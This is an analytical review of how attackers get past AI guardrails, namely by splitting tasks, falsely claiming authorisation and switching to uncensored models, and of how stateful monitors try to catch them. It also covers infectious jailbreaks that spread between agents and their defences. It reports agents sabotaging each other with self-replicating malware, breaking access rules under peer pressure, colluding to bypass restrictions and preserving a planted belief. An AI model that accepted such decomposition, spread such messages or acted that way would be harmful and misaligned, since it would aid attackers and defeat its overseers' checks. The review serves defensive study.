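Attackers divide tasks, though it is hard to tell how much this helps them. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. Some attackers had split risky work across sessions and files, which Talos considered an effective way past guardrails. But simply claiming to have permission or to own the target also worked in many cases. When one model refused, an attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

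These logs come from attackers who left them behind by mistake, so they may not represent more careful attackers. They also contain no success rate for dividing a task that could be compared with the rate for falsely claiming permission.

The clearest example of dividing a task is Hephaestus, a toolkit that attacks computer networks without human supervision. Mascellino credits the security firm Oasis Security with analysing it in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (2026). According to Talos, its operators defined more than a dozen agents with different roles and wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an attack. No agent had the full objective. The operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no evidence that any model had objected.

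Talos attributes this to the division of the work, since guardrails check each request separately. That is plausible, but in the same logs, models also helped attackers who merely claimed to have permission. Talos also points out that such tools can run on local uncensored models, which have no guardrails to evade.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude. Kothamasu and colleagues cite it as a case of division, in which the attackers broke a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran them over multiple interactions. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group that also posed as a security company doing defensive tests. The operation targeted about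 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of it. Dividing the task and lying about its purpose probably reinforced each other, because a believable purpose makes each piece easier to accept.

Attackers may sometimes divide a task without intending it as a tactic. Brown and colleagues cite the perpetrator of a January 2025 bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel, who asked ChatGPT several narrow questions instead of asking how to build a bomb. People also research harmless projects one question at a time, which makes the pattern difficult to police.

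### Judging requests together

Brown and colleagues first tested filters on single requests, as a baseline for stateful monitoring, which judges related requests together. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a standard filter, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided tasks. Training it on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

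They then built a monitor that judges users, using from 10 to 400 of each user's requests. It keeps the 30 with the highest individual risk scores, and a model reads them together to decide whether the user is harmful. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. A larger model may be better at working out what the 30 requests have in common.

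A monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests in memory works better than one that keeps the most recent, because a run of harmless requests can't push out the evidence. But false alarms still rose significantly for every classifier Brown and colleagues tried when attackers mixed a few harmful requests with many harmless ones.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that read one message with monitors that read everything up to that point. On divided tasks, reading everything raised AUC for all nine models tested, by 0.033 to 0.089. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.904 to 0.968. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, was one of the two that gained least. The harmful requests came from the same dataset on which earlier researchers had established the effect, so the result is stronger evidence that reading everything helps than of how much it helps.

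Even the single-message monitors scored far above Brown and colleagues' 0.60, probably because Brown and colleagues set a harder problem. Their harmless examples were pieces of questions on the same dangerous subjects, and a monitor's score depends heavily on which harmless requests it has to tell apart from the harmful ones.

It also gives little information about how many innocent people a monitor would flag. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, and a monitor catches every attacker but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. About 99% of the flagged users would be innocent. A provider could use such a monitor to decide which accounts to examine more closely, but not to block accounts automatically.

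*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the most encouraging test. Six testers with full knowledge of a monitor attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs over 2,985 sessions. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which they divided a task within one conversation, but that is a small sample, and a monitor that misses one attack in ten could catch all 29 by luck. The monitor also caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to manipulate the monitor itself.

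The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not within a single conversation. Changing user IDs didn't necessarily help the testers, because they kept reusing variants of the same attacks, which the monitor could connect.

### What a monitor cannot connect

An attacker who leaves no such traces is harder to catch. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* compares two cases in which the visible requests are the same but come from either one group that pools the answers or several independent users. A monitor that sees only the requests cannot tell these cases apart. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to that user. Providers could make this assumption more realistic by verifying customers' identities, as banks do, but people could no longer use AI anonymously,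 and several verified customers could still work together.

An attack is harder to detect when the attacker uses several providers. In Jones and colleagues' code experiment, Anthropic would have received only a request for ordinary code. A longer memory wouldn't have helped, because the malicious step happened on a different model.

*CARLIY0S*, an October 2026 report by the security vendor Straiker, describes a group that attacked Latin American banks using models from three companies, with Kimi, Claude and Grok in different roles. The group may have chosen each model for its abilities rather than to avoid detection, but each company would still have a record of only part of the attack. The companies could share data about suspicious users, but this would expose more private conversations to more people. That concern applies even to a monitor that keeps only 30 requests per user, because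 those are the requests most likely to be sensitive.

Even a complete record wouldn't always show whether the work was authorised. Someone hired to test a company's security may send the same requests as a criminal, from the first scan to the final break-in. Talos found logs from an apparently legitimate researcher that included a list of the systems the researcher was allowed to test. In other logs, it couldn't tell whether the client was real or invented to persuade the model. More history can show that someone is attacking a system, but permission has to be checked with the system's owner. Some models in the logs asked for proof of authorisation before continuing, but at other times an attacker only had to repeat that the work was legitimate.

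## When a jailbreak spreads from agent to agent

An infectious jailbreak makes an agent behave harmfully and pass the cause of that behaviour on to other agents. An ordinary agent compromise meets only the first of these conditions, and a harmless chain letter would meet only the second. The attacker only has to reach one agent, and the agents then spread the attack themselves. By contrast, an attacker who divides a task among agents has to send every piece of it.

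### One image among a million agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) introduced the idea with simulated agents that ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had a role, a record of its recent chats and an album with room for about ten images. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album.

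The researchers then put a hostile image into the system. An agent with this image in its album tended to pick it, ask a harmful question and hand the image to its partner. The partner tended to give a harmful answer and could pass the image on in later rounds.

In the largest run, nearly all of a million agents had produced the harmful text after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, the researchers started this run by putting the same image into the albums of 1,024 agents, although the figure for this result describes starting from a single randomly chosen agent. By their equations, starting from one agent would have added at least 14 rounds. They did start from one agent in groups of 256, and 90% of those agents had produced the harmful text at least once within about 17 rounds.

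In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading quickly, but many of the agents that held it did not produce the harmful text. A monitor that checks only for harmful output would miss these agents, which could still pass the image to one that would produce the text.

### When the spread stops

LLaVA-1.5 is now an old model, and the study's more lasting contribution is an equation for how such a jailbreak spreads. Let c be the share of agents carrying the jailbreak, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner when the carrier asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

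dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new carriers. With random pairing, a carrier questions a clean agent in a proportion c(1 − c) of the pairs, and a proportion β of those chats pass the jailbreak on. The term is divided by 2 because there is one pair for every two agents. The second term counts the carriers that recover.

Factoring out c gives dc/dt = c[β(1 − c)/2 − γ]. The bracketed term is largest, close to β/2 − γ, when almost no agents carry the jailbreak. If β is at most 2γ, the share of carriers can only fall, and the spread dies out. If β is greater than 2γ, a small outbreak grows toward c = 1 − 2γ/β, where the bracketed term is zero.

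Suppose that β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Gu and colleagues also solve the equation for the number of rounds, T, that one carrier among N agents needs to reach a share c:

T = [2/(β − 2γ)] × [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − βc))]

For a jailbreak to reach half of a population of one million agents, this gives (2/0.6) × (13.8 + 0.4), or about 47 rounds. A large population gives little protection because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N. A thousand times as many agents would add only 23 rounds.

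The same formulas show what a partial defence achieves, again with one carrier among a million agents:

| β | γ | Share that ends up carrying it | Rounds to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 75% | 39 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 117 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 25% | 120 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% | never |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0% | never |

Halving β still leaves half the agents carrying the jailbreak, but it triples the time available to notice the outbreak. Raising γ to 0.4 is just enough to stop the spread. If half the agents already carried the jailbreak, the share would take 45 rounds to fall to 5%, so a builder would want γ somewhat above 0.4.

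### Text, memory and newer models

The equation assumes identical agents that meet at random, store what they receive and keep the same β and γ throughout. Gu and colleagues' simulations mostly met these conditions by design, so the good fit they report is unsurprising. One exception was recovery, which came after a delay instead of at a constant rate γ. An agent receives an image in about half of the rounds, so ten newer images take about 20 rounds to push the hostile one out of its album.

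Memory matters even more when the jailbreak is text. A written instruction that Gu and colleagues tried for comparison infected no agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024) had more success with Prompt Infection, a text that gets each agent to pass a copy to the next. They tested it on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, including in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. These agents scored their memories to decide which to recall, and the infection died out after three turns unless the text manipulated its own score.

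*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on more recent models. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models were among those tested. The team used an automated search to find messages that spread, then tried them in two settings.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to persuade the others of a belief. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it ended up clearly advocating that belief in its memory file. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. Infected Gemini agents often wrote code to preserve or spread the belief, but in only one of 20 runs did they go as far as sending a command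 to the cloud service that hosted them.

The second setting was closer to a large open network. Two agents met briefly, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. The messages contained instructions to copy them further and to take an action, which ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advert to deleting a user's files. If an infected agent had saved the message in the file it loads as standing instructions, it infected the next agent 55% of the time. If it had saved the message elsewhere, the rate was only 17%, mostly because it never tried to pass the message on.

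Most infected agents had used the standing-instructions file, so the average infection rate was about 50%. At that rate, each infected agent would have to meet more than two clean ones for the outbreak to grow.

These rates varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the message even when the researchers put it in the model's standing instructions, and it warned its partner. GPT-5.4 had resisted messages about AI supremacy but was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5, so resistance to one kind of content is a poor predictor of resistance to another.

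Using a mixture of models helps only if some of them resist the particular jailbreak. Gu and colleagues ran half of their agents on a different model, and the image still infected nearly all the agents, but the researchers had prepared it for both models. If some agents are fully immune, the equation implies that the spread stops once their share reaches 1 − 2γ/β. In the worked example, three quarters of the agents would have to be immune.

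Random pairing is the least realistic assumption. In one version of the coding project, the first infected agent could message only one other, which was connected to the rest, and infections were much rarer. But a system may have connections that its builder didn't plan. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that two supposedly separate work environments for a coding agent could exchange data under the default settings. The researchers supplied the network address, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find this path on its own.

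Evidence from deployed networks is thin but fairly reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but no sign that any had been very successful. The search that had worked before failed to find a message that spread on their simplified copy of the site. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts diluted the content. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, and only when a conventional malicious program did part of the copying.

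### A bias that no message mentions

An influence can spread between agents without containing anything a filter would recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents in a chain to favour a three-digit number that the model associated with a certain animal. The agents discussed the number. The researchers discarded the few conversations that named the animal, then asked each agent for its favourite animal.

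With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the most effective number for "lion" made the first agent name lions 66 times as often as random numbers did, and the last agent about 6 times as often. The effect on the last agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers chosen to make answers more truthful with numbers chosen to make them less truthful. The share of correct answers differed by only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the best and worst numbers. By comparison, telling the model to behave badly lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

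The experiment falls short of an infectious jailbreak, since the agents broke no guardrail and the bias weakened as it spread. The association also depends on the model, so a number that biases one model may not affect another. The experiment matters more for detection, because reading every message would not reveal the bias.

### Harm with no attacker

Harmful conduct that starts among the agents themselves is the hardest case to classify. One agent's message can act as a jailbreak on another even if nobody designed it to. But the conduct is infectious only if it passed from agent to agent, and most of the evidence does not show that it did.

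Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and at first unaware of the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging one another, with methods that included self-replicating malware. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Although the malware may have spread between agents, the hostile behaviour probably didn't, since each agent had its own reason to fight.

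Agents can also misbehave in the same way because they run on the same model and face the same situation. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Cutting communication between agents would help distinguish this from contagion. If they still misbehave at the same rate, contagion isn't the cause.

*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) reports a test by the security vendor Check Point that isolates the influence of teammates more clearly. In the test, an agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions barred it from opening. Before each step, it read updates that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the violation rate fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. But when teammates first promised to follow the rule and then reported breaking it, the rate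 rose with the number of such reversals, from 44% with none to 98% with eight.

This is a serious problem for the assumption that β is constant. If each rule-breaker makes the next violation more likely, an outbreak could spread slowly from one agent, or not at all, but accelerate once several are involved. A filter that looks for persuasion would probably miss the spread, because the most effective messages made no request. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. The result comes from one model, in a scenario that the researchers had tuned so that the agent was close to undecided. The teammates were scripted, so the agent's violations could not influence them in turn.

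Wu and colleagues also tested a single step of transmission. They gave agents a record of work that ended just before a harmful action and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the harmful action directly. The record appeared to be the agent's own earlier work, which may influence it more than a message from another agent would. A model with weakened refusals produced the record, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often such records would arise naturally.

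Emergence AI, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Its September 2026 study found that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions, according to Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*. In an earlier Emergence simulation, Verdict reported, agents committed theft and arson, and their long-run behaviour differed sharply between models under identical rules. Emergence has a commercial interest in the subject, so independent replication would be valuable. Agents that team up also haven't necessarily spread a jailbreak to one another, since each may already have a reason to break the rules.

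Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI's test agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring and used models with reduced refusals, so the incident is weak evidence about normal guardrails.

### Lowering β, raising γ and what it costs

The simplest defence against infectious jailbreaks is a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, and infections almost disappeared, even when the researchers searched for new messages to overcome the warning. The warning mainly lowers β, and it sometimes also raises γ, because warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files.

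Other defences change how agents receive messages. Lee and Tiwari propose tagging messages as coming from another agent, alongside other safeguards. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested four changes to the design of a six-agent system, which together cut the success rate of 14 kinds of prompt injection from 31.2% to 4.2%. The same proportional cut would lower β in the worked example from 0.8 to about 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.2, though this comparison is only illustrative because the success rate does not measure the chance of transmission per meeting.

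Builders can also remove the routes a jailbreak uses to spread. In Wu and colleagues' test, turning off the receiving environment's network access blocked the transfer, and the environment could still run its own code. Preventing agents from rewriting the file that holds their standing instructions should also help, because messages spread much better from that file. With both restrictions, agents can no longer share work over the network or save lasting instructions for themselves.

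Recovery is harder to improve. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, shrinking the albums that serve as the agents' memory from ten images to two made the agents forget the hostile image sooner. In one typical version, 54% of agents produced the harmful text in round 16, down from 78% with the larger albums. The share still passed 90%, but about five rounds later.

Some researchers have tried a "cure factor", a harmless item that spreads faster than the jailbreak and that agents retrieve in its place. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), which proposes an alternative, argues that the cure factor makes agents' responses more alike and suppresses the symptoms without curing the agents. If so, the cure factor mostly lowers the infection rate β and leaves the recovery rate γ unchanged. Greater similarity is also a problem if similar agents tend to make the same mistakes, as Anthropic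 found.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* by Peigné and colleagues (2025), which Wu and colleagues cite, found that defences against spreading malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together. Anthropic's experiments suggest why, although they involved lies and unshared facts, not jailbreaks. In one, an agent had to notice that one of its four sources was lying. In another, groups of four could choose correctly only if they listened to a member who had information the others lacked. Being more suspicious helps agents with the first task but makes them worse at the second.

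However, better judgement about whom to believe can improve both security and cooperation, at least on tasks like these. Mythos 5 did best on both tasks. Its groups chose correctly about 85% of the time in the second experiment, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models.

A narrow warning may also disrupt less work than general distrust. Agents rarely need to copy a colleague's instructions into their own permanent files and send them on, so refusing should interfere with little ordinary work. Such refusals would not help against the hidden bias in Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment or the teammates in Laurmaa's, where no message contained instructions to copy it. An agent that ignored all reports of what its colleagues had done would be safer from peer pressure but of little use in a team.
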